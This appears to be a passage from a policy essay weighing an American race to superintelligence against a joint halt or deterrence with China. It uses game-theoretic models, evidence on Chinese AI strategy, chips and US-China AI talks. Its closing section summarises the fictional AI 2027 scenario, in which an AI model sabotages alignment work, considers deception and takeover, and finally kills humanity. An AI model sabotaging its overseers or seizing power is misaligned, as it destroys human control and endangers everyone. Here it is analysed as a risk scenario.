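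Few people advocate halting alone, so the more important comparison is between racing and a joint halt. A joint halt could fail if the rival cheated and gained ground. If *p* is 0.3 and failure would cut the government's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.4, the expected loss would be 0.51 after a failed halt, against 0.37 for racing from the start. Attempting a halt is still worthwhile if it has more than about a 27 per cent chance of holding. This threshold rises to 49 per cent if *p* is 0.1 and falls to 5 per cent if *p* is 0.8.

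Deterrence could fail more violently, since it might lead to war as well as a race. If the harm from failure is set at 0.8, deterrence is better than racing when its chance of holding is above about 54 per cent.

Three governments could therefore all put the risk of losing control at 30 per cent and choose three different policies:

| Chance that a joint halt holds | Chance that deterrence holds | Loss from racing | Loss from attempting a joint halt | Loss from deterrence | Best choice |
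|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.48 | Joint halt |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.24 | Deterrence |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.48 | Race |

These rows roughly match the views of Scher and colleagues, Hendrycks and colleagues, and Aschenbrenner, though none has published such estimates.

All the numbers are illustrative. The model also treats a successful halt as having no downside, although people would have to wait for any medicines or wealth that superintelligence could bring. Delay might also be dangerous. The expert papers in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) consider whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race. Someone who most feared that period would have a reason to get through it quickly.

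The model also treats *p* and *q* as fixed, whatever the government does. Several critics of racing dispute this.

### How competition reduces caution

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) treat the risk of disaster as something competitors choose. In their model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster.

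Each team's "enmity" towards the others ranges from 0, where the team does not care who wins, to 1, where it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

Suppose teams' capabilities range from 0 to 1 and no team knows any team's capability, including its own. By the paper's formulas, two teams with maximum enmity would each choose a safety level of 0.5, giving a 50 per cent chance of disaster. With five such teams, the chance would be 80 per cent. If enmity were half the maximum, two teams would take full precautions, and five would run a 60 per cent risk.

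More information can increase the risk. If two teams with maximum enmity knew each other's capabilities, the risk would rise from 50 to 67 per cent, because the leading team would take fewer precautions if it knew its rival was close behind.

Even a small effect of this kind could change the advice. With *p* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.7 in the model, the expected loss is 0.37 from racing and about 0.46 from halting alone, so racing is better. If the pressure of the race raised the government's own chance of losing control to slightly above 0.4, halting alone would be better.

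Advocates of a race can find support in the same paper. When capabilities are known, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to complete safety. A long enough lead would therefore allow full precautions, as Aschenbrenner and Amodei hope. Armstrong and colleagues also recommend merging teams in most situations, which supports combining the American laboratories. Their result on information somewhat favours Aschenbrenner's secrecy over the transparency that Hendrycks and colleagues want, although they warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

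A bid for dominance would probably increase enmity, so the leader would need a longer lead to be just as careful. Teams in the model also cannot choose to build nothing, so it can show how careful competitors would be but not whether they should compete.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

Whether states should compete depends partly on what each would do if it trusted the other to stop. Advocates of a race usually assume a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state would race anyway. Many of their critics see a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, in which each would prefer to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give payoffs for both, where a higher number is better:

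| What happens | Payoff to a state in a prisoner's dilemma | Payoff to a state in a trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both states hold back | 3 | 5 |
| It races and the other holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both states race | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back and the other races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Its payoff is 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the other races. Both states therefore race and get 2 each, though each would have got 3 if both had held back. Promises do not help, because each state would gain by breaking its promise.

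In the trust dilemma, if one state holds back, the other gets a payoff of 5 by also holding back and only 3 by racing. A state should race only if it thinks the other probably will. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, so the states need to build enough confidence in each other to choose restraint.

With these payoffs, a state should hold back if there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other will. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assign payoffs of 10 to mutual restraint, 2 to racing alone, 1 to mutual racing and 0 to restraint alone, which lowers the required chance to one in nine. They conclude that even far from perfect inspections could make cooperation possible. But the payoffs are invented, so the exact thresholds mean little.

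### What winning is worth

The expected-loss model is a trust dilemma whenever *p* is above zero. In the model, a controlled success is no better than a world without superintelligence, so a government that knew its rival had stopped would gain nothing by continuing. The model therefore describes a government that races only in self-defence.

A government that wanted dominance or great wealth would have a reason to keep racing even if its rival had stopped. If success were worth a gain of *g*, on a scale where a catastrophe is a loss of 1, racing would be worthwhile if the expected gain, (1 − *p*)*g*, were greater than the expected loss, *p*. The gain from success would have to exceed about 0.11 at *p* = 0.1, 0.43 at *p* = 0.3 and 4 at *p* = 0.8.

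*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, makes the same comparison. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma when the risk passes 10 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. A commenter objected that winning might be as good as a catastrophe is bad, since superintelligence could save a leader from ageing and death. The threshold would then be 50 per cent.

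The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued on social media that nuclear deterrence is a poor model for an agreement not to build AGI. A country can own nuclear weapons without using them, but Ash wrote that with AGI, "making it and 'firing' it are the same action". A country that kept the agreement while its rival secretly built AGI would have no way to retaliate.

The post is right that this does not create a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that was sure its rival would hold back would still prefer to do the same. But Ash's point means that each state needs more confidence in its rival before it holds back. If holding back alone were worth −5 instead of 0 in the trust dilemma above, each state would need to be 75 per cent confident that the other would hold back, instead of 33 per cent.

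*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), reaches a more general condition by comparing the advantage of accelerating with the risk that it creates for everyone. Suppose the first country to reach AGI gets a payoff of 10 and the other gets 2. If both develop it at normal speed, each has a 50 per cent chance of being first. If one country can raise its chance to 80 per cent by accelerating alone, its expected payoff rises by 2.4. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if the shared risk lowers each country's expected payoff by less than 2.4, and a trust dilemma if the reduction is larger.

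Profits from ordinary AI could make restraint unstable. In a second version of the model, countries earn returns in each round until AGI arrives. Suppose the shared risk carries a loss of 3, AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, and each country chooses one speed and keeps to it. The countries would on average collect nine rounds of returns before AGI arrived. A country would then gain by accelerating alone if doing so earned it as little as 0.07 more per round, even though the risk was large enough to keep restraint stable without those profits.

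Cooperation is easier if countries can respond to one another's choices, since each can threaten to accelerate if the other does. Abraham and colleagues point out that this threat works only if countries can detect acceleration. A later RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), finds that cumulative risks such as misuse and proliferation could also create conditions for cooperation.

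These models mostly treat the two countries as equals, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows one to be ahead. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. In their model, a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses to make its AI safe can still win without that risk.

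For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, their formulas give these results:

- If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both states race.
- If it is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, they face a trust dilemma.
- If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each would pause even if the other raced.

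In the model, a state that is far ahead may choose to pause while the other races for a small chance of overtaking it. This is a problem for Amodei's plan to slow down from a position of strength, because the trailing country may not slow down too. The result also gives only limited support for a halt, since the model assumes that a temporary pause is enough to make superintelligence safe.

### Why a race might defeat its own purpose

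The case for racing assumes that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational enough to understand this. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both premises are true, a race would threaten the security it is meant to protect.

Like Hendrycks and colleagues, they think a rival might attack an American project. They consider three ways in which the United States might avoid this:

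- The rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no reason to hurry.
- The United States might keep its progress secret, but the project would be too large to hide.
- The rival might expect to win, but then the race would be too close to leave any time for safety.

Espionage presents a similar problem. The United States will struggle to keep its lead if rivals can steal the project's research, but rivals have more reason to attack if they cannot steal it.

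A state that avoided war would still have to control the AI it built. Its rivals would also have advanced AI, so it would probably need a very sudden leap in capability to gain a decisive advantage, and control is most likely to fail during such a leap. Even if developers kept control, the few people in charge might gain as much power over their fellow citizens as over other countries.

Katzke and Futerman describe war, loss of control and the concentration of power as three successive barriers to winning. If a state had an 80 per cent chance of getting past each one, it would have about a 51 per cent chance of getting past all three. Including these barriers in the expected-loss model would add the losses from war to *R*, and a controlled success would no longer have a loss of zero.

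A government might accept all this and still race because it thought the alternative was worse. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction. Racing therefore carries half the risk of an equally bad outcome. Katzke and Futerman reply that both countries would prefer that neither built it, so they should look for a way to trust each other. Aschenbrenner objects that such trust could not last because of the risk of breakout.

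Advocates of a race may also doubt that a rival would attack. Even Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, who oppose racing in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over apparently harmless AI work by a nuclear-armed rival. But they think an attack would be more likely if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way.

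Arms control often fails because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be an exception, because it would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would not yet be part of the economy. This is doubtful if companies build superintelligence. They sell the models they develop along the way, so their progress may look much like ordinary business.

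### Whether racing makes a rival race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the case for racing from premises much like Aschenbrenner's. They start with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and change them in three steps.

They first lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1, because they think advocates of a race underestimate the dangers. Alignment could prevent an AI from seizing power against its developers' wishes, but it would not stop a dictator from misusing an obedient AI or a rival from starting a war. Laws and institutions take time to adapt. Safety tests are of little use if a developer is under too much competitive pressure to stop when a model fails them. If a race doubled the pace of development, researchers would have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next.

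Next they lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt that the winner would dominate. A small lead might not be enough, and rivals could close a larger one by stealing models or sabotaging the leader. This weakens the motive for racing, but it also weakens the argument in *The Manhattan Trap*, since a rival has less reason to start a war over an advantage that would not be decisive.

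After these two changes, racing is still never the worse choice. A state does equally well by racing or holding back if the other state holds back, and better by racing if the other state races. The trust dilemma appears only when they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, on the grounds that cooperation would reduce the risks of AI and perhaps of war. Their conclusion therefore depends on effective cooperation being possible, which Aschenbrenner denies. He could also dispute the first change, because researchers may need to study the most advanced models, or use them as assistants, to make progress on alignment.

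Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn, as Aschenbrenner's critics do, that a state that races may provoke its rival into racing too. This argument does not depend on exact payoffs. In the expected-loss model, *q* would then depend partly on the government's own behaviour. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not think the race has begun, and Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear bent on racing.

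They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. In the expected-loss model, racing is then better than halting alone at any value of *p* below 1, unless the race itself makes losing control more likely. A government that is unsure what its rival will do has to weigh two possible mistakes. At *p* = 0.3, halting while the rival carries on raises the expected loss by 0.28 compared with racing, and racing against a rival that would have stopped raises it by 0.37 compared with halting.

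## Is China racing toward AGI?

The case for an American race is much weaker if China is not racing. People who say that it is often combine three claims:

1. Chinese companies are trying to build AGI.
2. The Chinese state is directing resources towards reaching AGI before the United States.
3. The Chinese state wants AGI because it expects a decisive military advantage from it.

There is good evidence that Chinese companies want to build AGI. The evidence that the Chinese state is trying to build it first is mixed, and there is little public evidence that the state is counting on AGI for military dominance.

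### What the companies want

In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI "a certainty" and said the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, quotes Wu and adds that the investment firm Shanda hired a Tsinghua University professor to build an AGI venture. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has also said that AGI is his company's goal.

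Chinese laboratories may copy American models through distillation, but they also do original research. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan described how DeepSeek had redesigned the attention mechanism, the part of a language model that relates each piece of text to the others, so that it needs less computing and memory. Z.ai, another Chinese company, adopted the approach. Moonshot AI developed its own design, which can handle up to a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once.

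Chinese companies' ambitions to build AGI matter even if the Chinese government has no plan to win a race to it. A halt would fail if these companies carried on, so Beijing would have to restrain them, just as Washington would have to restrain OpenAI and Anthropic.

But a company's goals are poor evidence of its government's goals. Johnson treats Wu's remark as a sign that the party-state now considers general intelligence attainable and necessary. American executives make similar remarks, and these do not show that the US government plans to build superintelligence.

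### What Beijing's plans say

Johnson, a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, argues that official texts show the state pursuing AGI. The main ones he cites are:

- **2017:** The national AI plan listed mathematical models and theory for "general artificial intelligence" among its research aims.
- **2018:** Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that AI was a "key strategic lever" in global technological competition.
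- **2020:** Beijing's city government and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence.
- **2023:** The city published measures to pool compute, pay for research on large models and explore "new paths toward AGI".
- **April 2025:** Xi urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. Shanghai announced an AGI programme the same month.
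- **August 2025:** The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the "AI Plus" plan for using AI throughout the economy, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035.

Other researchers have found state support for the same goal. SCSP (2025), a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, counts at least two national programmes that openly aim at AGI. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has identified scientists with ties to China who say they are pursuing general AI, many of them by studying the brain. According to the CSET paper *China's Cognitive AI Research*, these scientists assume that modelling human cognition will lead to more capable AI. If they are right, China might depend less on huge clusters of the chips that American export controls restrict.

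Some of this evidence depends on translation. The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". Johnson usually translates it as AGI, while CSET uses "General Purpose AI". The difference matters for two competitions he cites, one in Inner Mongolia that attracted more than 120 businesses and one in Anhui province with more than 300 teams. Both were for applications, and a local government may reward companies for finding uses for a chatbot without trying to build AI that can do nearly all intellectual work.

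Xi's speeches are also less explicit than Johnson's conclusion. Johnson acknowledges that Xi did not use the term AGI in 2018, and the passages Johnson quotes from the 2025 speech are about AI in general. Xi also told the Politburo in 2025 to "face up to the gap" in basic theory and core technologies, according to *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, testimony by Anthropic's head of national security (Chhabra, 2025). A leader who wanted his country to catch up and stop depending on foreign technology could say all this without wanting to be the first to build superintelligence.

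The AI Plus plan is mostly about putting AI to use. It calls for AI models in science, companies organised around AI and AI agents in public administration. Johnson writes that the plan made "applied AGI" a national benchmark, but that phrase is his own. *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025) sums up Chinese policy as putting adoption ahead of AGI. *American Affairs* describes what may be the most influential view in China, which treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity. On this view, the country that finds the most uses for AI benefits more than the one with the most advanced model.

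Johnson replies that Beijing can pursue both adoption and advanced research. Adoption brings economic growth and political legitimacy, while advanced research gives the state control over the technology. This is a good answer to the claim that China does not care about AGI, but it does not show that the leadership thinks AGI is near or that being first would be decisive.

*Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is more cautious. It considers four interpretations of Chinese behaviour and concludes that the truth is a "messy" and changing mixture of them. It finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the "North Star" for Chinese AI that it is for Silicon Valley, and might never be. This fits the documents better than the view that China is running a secret national crash programme or the view that it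 is indifferent to AGI.

### Chips, money and the gap between models

If Beijing believed it was in a race that would end within a few years, it would probably be spending heavily and buying the best chips it could get. Recent estimates suggest that China is far behind in chips but much closer in models:

| Measure | Estimate | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| How far the best Chinese models trail American ones | At least several months (May 2026) | Estimates reported by Anthropic |
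| Computing power of the AI chips Huawei makes, as a share of Nvidia's | 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027 | An analysis of both companies' plans, cited by Anthropic |
| Performance of China's best AI chips | About a quarter of that of the best American designs (December 2025) | Chhabra |
| American compute compared with that of China's AI sector, if Washington tightened its controls | About 11 times as much | A study cited by Anthropic |
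| Investment in AI | Almost nine times as much in the United States (January 2025) | SCSP |

Most of these figures reached the public through Anthropic, which campaigns for tighter chip controls. They are also rough. Chhabra told the Senate that American-designed chips were about four times as capable as Chinese ones, and that companies probably made about 100 times as many of them. Together, those numbers put China's output of computing power at 0.25 per cent of America's, far below the 4 per cent in the table. The two estimates cover different periods and may count different chips, but both imply a very large gap. Even at 4 per cent, Huawei would have to produce 25 times as much computing power to match Nvidia.

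Chinese laboratories have kept their models close to the American ones through efficient designs, distillation, and smuggled or rented American chips. The small lag shows that the companies are capable, but it is weak evidence of what the state wants.

It may also understate the American advantage in an intelligence explosion. A country with an eleventh of the compute and equally efficient models could run only about an eleventh as many automated researchers, so a lag of a few months could grow quickly.

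China's state spending on AI appears modest compared with what American companies spend. Anthropic says Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the state-owned Bank of China's announcement of a 1 trillion yuan programme, or about $140 billion. A few large American technology companies together spend more than that on data centres and equipment in a year. It is also roughly a seventh of the cost of the single data centre that Aschenbrenner expects to win the race. The comparison leaves out some of China's support for AI, including local subsidies and cheap electricity.

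Beijing's policy on imported chips is stronger evidence against a crash programme to build AGI. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy with an American licence. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to develop its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese officials have also discouraged such purchases. A government that expected AGI within a year or two would want chips immediately, wherever they came from. Protecting Huawei, a domestic chipmaker, makes more sense for a government that is planning for a decade or more and fears another embargo.

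The companies appear to be in more of a hurry. Anthropic reports that executives at leading Chinese laboratories blame export controls for their shortage of compute and worry about falling further behind. One executive at a Chinese cloud company said access to restricted American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect.

### What the armed forces want

China is trying to gain military advantages from AI. Anthropic says strategists in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) see what they call "intelligentization" as a way to catch up with the American armed forces and eventually surpass them. The PLA has bought Chinese AI systems, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, told a Senate committee in April that the PLA saw AI's value for finding targets and working out an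 enemy's intentions (The Washington Times, 2026).

These are uses of existing AI, and the United States has similar ones. They do not show that Chinese commanders expect AGI to overcome an enemy's nuclear deterrent, as Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could. Any plans to use AGI this way would be secret, so their absence from public sources is only weak evidence that they do not exist.

CNAS also doubts that AGI would automatically make its owner dominant. It would produce wealth or military power only if the owner applied it to useful tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives. If Chinese leaders agree, they may see adopting AI as their best way to compete. Chhabra points out that China's manufacturing and defence industries are more than twice the size of America's, and its shipbuilding capacity is more than 200 times as large. China might therefore make better use of powerful AI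 even if an American company built it first.

China could therefore emphasize AI adoption and still be in an intense military rivalry. But this rivalry would differ from the one in Aschenbrenner's essays, where a lead of a few months could be decisive.

### How Aschenbrenner's forecasts about China have fared

In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought that China had shown it could make 7-nanometre chips, which are several years behind the best, and had a reasonable chance of mass-producing them within a few years. Chhabra testified in December 2025 that China was still struggling to make them at scale because export restrictions keep it from buying ASML's most advanced machines. Anthropic adds that China cannot make enough of the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Chhabra and Anthropic both have a reason to emphasise how well the controls work, but China's limited output still suggests that Aschenbrenner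 overestimated how quickly it could expand production.

Aschenbrenner's forecast about electricity looks much better. Chhabra says that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. It also keeps a reserve of 80 to 100 per cent above what it needs, while American regional grids typically keep about 15 per cent. One year's additions could in theory supply four of the 100-gigawatt data centres that Aschenbrenner imagined, but they would supply fewer in practice because most of the new capacity was solar and wind, which do not run all the time. China also lacks the chips to fill such data centres, so its advantage in electricity has not yet produced an advantage in AI.

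Aschenbrenner's predictions about theft are harder to judge. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips. Ding took them before Aschenbrenner published his essays, so the case supports his description of poor security more than his predictions. There is no well-documented public case of China stealing the weights of a leading American model, which is what he feared most. But a successful theft might never become public, and distillation gives Chinese companies some of the same benefits without a break-in.

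The designs Chan describes suggest that Chinese researchers can also find important algorithmic improvements on their own. Better security would therefore protect less of the American lead than Aschenbrenner assumed.

Official interest in AGI has grown in China, but there is no public evidence of the all-out state effort he expected. He could reply that China's leaders have not yet understood what is at stake, and that he expected governments to react late and suddenly. His forecast could therefore still come true, but the United States cannot act as if it already has.

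### What Beijing has agreed to

Xi and Trump met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. After their May meeting in Beijing, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that officials held the first round in September as part of trade negotiations. A commentary from Fudan University had predicted that using the trade negotiators would steer the talks towards issues such as export controls.

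Later in September Xi made a state visit to Washington. The official list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), contains two commitments on AI. The governments would establish an AI Dialogue to discuss risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and create a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

The White House called the same arrangement a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI of any kind, and Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to use it. The Chinese list refers only to AI. The American wording is therefore not evidence that Beijing shares the fear of systems vastly better than humans.

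Neither the US nor China has said publicly which incidents would require a warning. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that they also had not said who would staff the AI safety channel or what would happen after an alert. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

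Xi told Trump that their countries competed in AI but had even more reasons to cooperate, according to *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (Xinhua, 2026). Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that a fair relationship meant "not pursuing unilateral absolute advantages" (*China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit*, Wang, 2026). Taken literally, this would rule out a strategic monopoly for either country. But a government that was behind and wanted its rival to slow down would likely say the same thing.

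Before the third meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing AI models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Washington announced tighter restrictions on AI chips three days before the leaders met on November 19. Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told NBC that they both favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, as BigGo Finance reported in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

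Bessent gave the most specific account of the Shenzhen meeting, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. In its account, Xinhua did not mention military decisions or say whether the November round of the AI Dialogue took place.

These agreements show that Beijing is willing to discuss some dangers as shared problems, which could help build the confidence that both sides need to cooperate in a trust dilemma. But none of them limits training, chips or research, so they do not show whether Beijing would accept a halt. Governments can also discuss shared dangers while they race. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and kept building nuclear weapons for decades.

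### Whether American racing could start a Chinese race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). In one passage, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* similarly describes the real race to AGI as mainly among American companies, and warns that many people who promote the story of a race with China stand to gain from it through investments or weaker regulation.

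The criticism is fair when applied to the claim that Beijing is already racing for dominance. It is less convincing about Chinese companies, since Alibaba's chief executive announced superintelligence as a goal without American prompting. A government that was behind would also have reasons to hide its ambitions, so official silence does not show that Beijing isn't racing.

Some developments would be much better evidence of a state-led race:

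- The government sets a date for reaching AGI, with targets for research as well as adoption.
- It makes Alibaba, DeepSeek and other companies pool their chips and researchers in one project.
- It buys every advanced foreign chip it can get, even at Huawei's expense.
- The armed forces or security services take control of the leading laboratories.

Smaller signs are harder to interpret. Reuters has reported that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, and Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models private instead of publishing the weights. Both would make sense in a race, but officials may instead fear that researchers will reveal secrets or face arrest abroad, and companies may want to make more money from their models.

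American behaviour could make the stronger signs of racing more likely. Rinehart describes a 2025 event at which Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked why AI had not done more to destabilise US-China relations. Krejsa said that if he were Xi and listened to what American laboratories said about AI, he would find even a tenuous American lead nearly intolerable. One possible explanation is that Chinese leaders do not yet believe the laboratories. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that whether China races will depend partly on how Beijing judges the pace of progress and the difficulty of catching up.

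More capable American models could change that judgment even without talk of a race in Washington. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with strong hacking abilities, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had a Gatling gun. Official statements could add to the alarm. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote the US government's AI Action Plan, which calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win. CNAS recommends that Washington rehearse when and how it might stop China from developing AGI, and prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. Chinese planners could reasonably treat such texts as evidence of American intentions, just as Johnson treats Xi's speeches as evidence of China's.

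American policy did not create China's ambitions in AI. China's national AI plan dates from 2017, and Anthropic notes that Beijing began its major chip programmes years before the export controls. China would probably continue to develop AI whatever the United States did. But a large American project could persuade Beijing to shift its focus from self-sufficiency and adoption to reaching superintelligence first. Signs of a state-led race would then appear in China soon after the American project began, and officials in Washington would struggle to tell whether Beijing had always intended to race or was responding to that project.

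## Do short timelines favour racing?

The evidence that Beijing is racing is mixed, and a few more years would make its intentions clearer. People who expect superintelligence within a few years can reply that the United States has no time to wait. Their argument has five steps:

1. Superintelligence could arrive within a few years.
2. Negotiating a treaty and building the means to verify it would take longer.
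3. Rivals would have little time to catch up, so the present lead may decide the outcome.
4. Only institutions that already exist, such as the American government and the leading laboratories, can act in time.
5. The United States should therefore use them to win.

The second step has support from Anthropic, which would like the option to pause. In the company's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that governments took decades to build the equipment and trust behind earlier arms-control inspections, and that "we don't have that long."

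The same forecast also supports the opposite conclusion. Alignment research takes years too. If researchers have two years instead of ten, whoever builds superintelligence is more likely to lose control of it, so stopping becomes more urgent. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its short timelines, reasons this way. Its plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 assumes that it would otherwise arrive in 2030. The group wants to spread development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Even with this delay, only 8 per cent of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) likewise warns that an intelligence explosion could begin this year and supports efforts to slow AI down.

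In the expected-loss model described earlier, a short timeline does not by itself determine whether a government should race, because it lowers the chance that a joint halt will hold but also raises the chance of losing control. Suppose a government with a ten-year timeline puts the chance of losing control at 10 per cent and the chance that a halt holds at 60 per cent. It should attempt the halt, which needs only a 49 per cent chance of holding to be worthwhile. Now suppose the timeline is two years and the halt's chance of holding falls to 20 per cent. If the chance of losing control rises to 30 per cent, the halt would need a 27 per cent chance of holding, so racing is better. If the chance of losing control rises to 50 per cent instead, the halt would need only a 15 per cent chance, so the government should still attempt it.

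### What else the argument for racing needs

Short timelines favour racing only if several other claims are also true:

- The two governments cannot reach even a simple agreement in time.
- The rival would carry on if the United States stopped, and is close enough to win.
- A small lead would be decisive.
- Hurrying would add little to the risk of losing control, or a rival's victory would be about as bad as a catastrophe.

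A government that could merge its laboratories within months could also order them to stop within months, so the first claim does not follow from the time a full treaty takes. It would be harder to know whether the other country had stopped. Hendrycks expects satellites to spot the largest data centres, but Anthropic warns that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Even when a data centre is visible, inspectors would still have to find out what its chips are doing.

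Whether a small lead would be decisive depends on how fast AI improves after AGI, which is separate from when AGI arrives. If AGI came in 2027 but took ten years to produce superintelligence, rivals would have time to catch up and governments to negotiate.

Frightened leaders may not check these premises. Kannegieter warned in 2024 that leaders who thought the next few years would decide an existential contest could "rationalize almost anything" to win it.

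### One forecast, two endings

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, follows one forecast to two endings. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates coding in March 2027. By September it has 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 running at about 50 times human thinking speed, and it makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind. American companies have 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and China has 10 per cent. Chinese officials propose arms control, but American diplomats do not take up the offer.

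OpenBrain's researchers then find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. Adding noise to its copies improves their performance on some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been sabotaging the work. Probes of its internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. The evidence is inconclusive, and in October a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to stop using the model. Those who want to continue argue that slowing down would give up the lead unless the United States attacked Chinese data centres or negotiated a last-minute treaty.

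In the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps developing its AI. The US government deploys it throughout the armed forces, partly because of the race with China. Once there are enough robots to replace people, the AI kills everyone with a biological weapon. In the slowdown ending, the United States pools its companies' compute, brings in outside researchers and switches to models whose reasoning people can read. This produces a superintelligence that obeys a small committee. China's superintelligence is misaligned but weaker, and the United States makes a deal with it.

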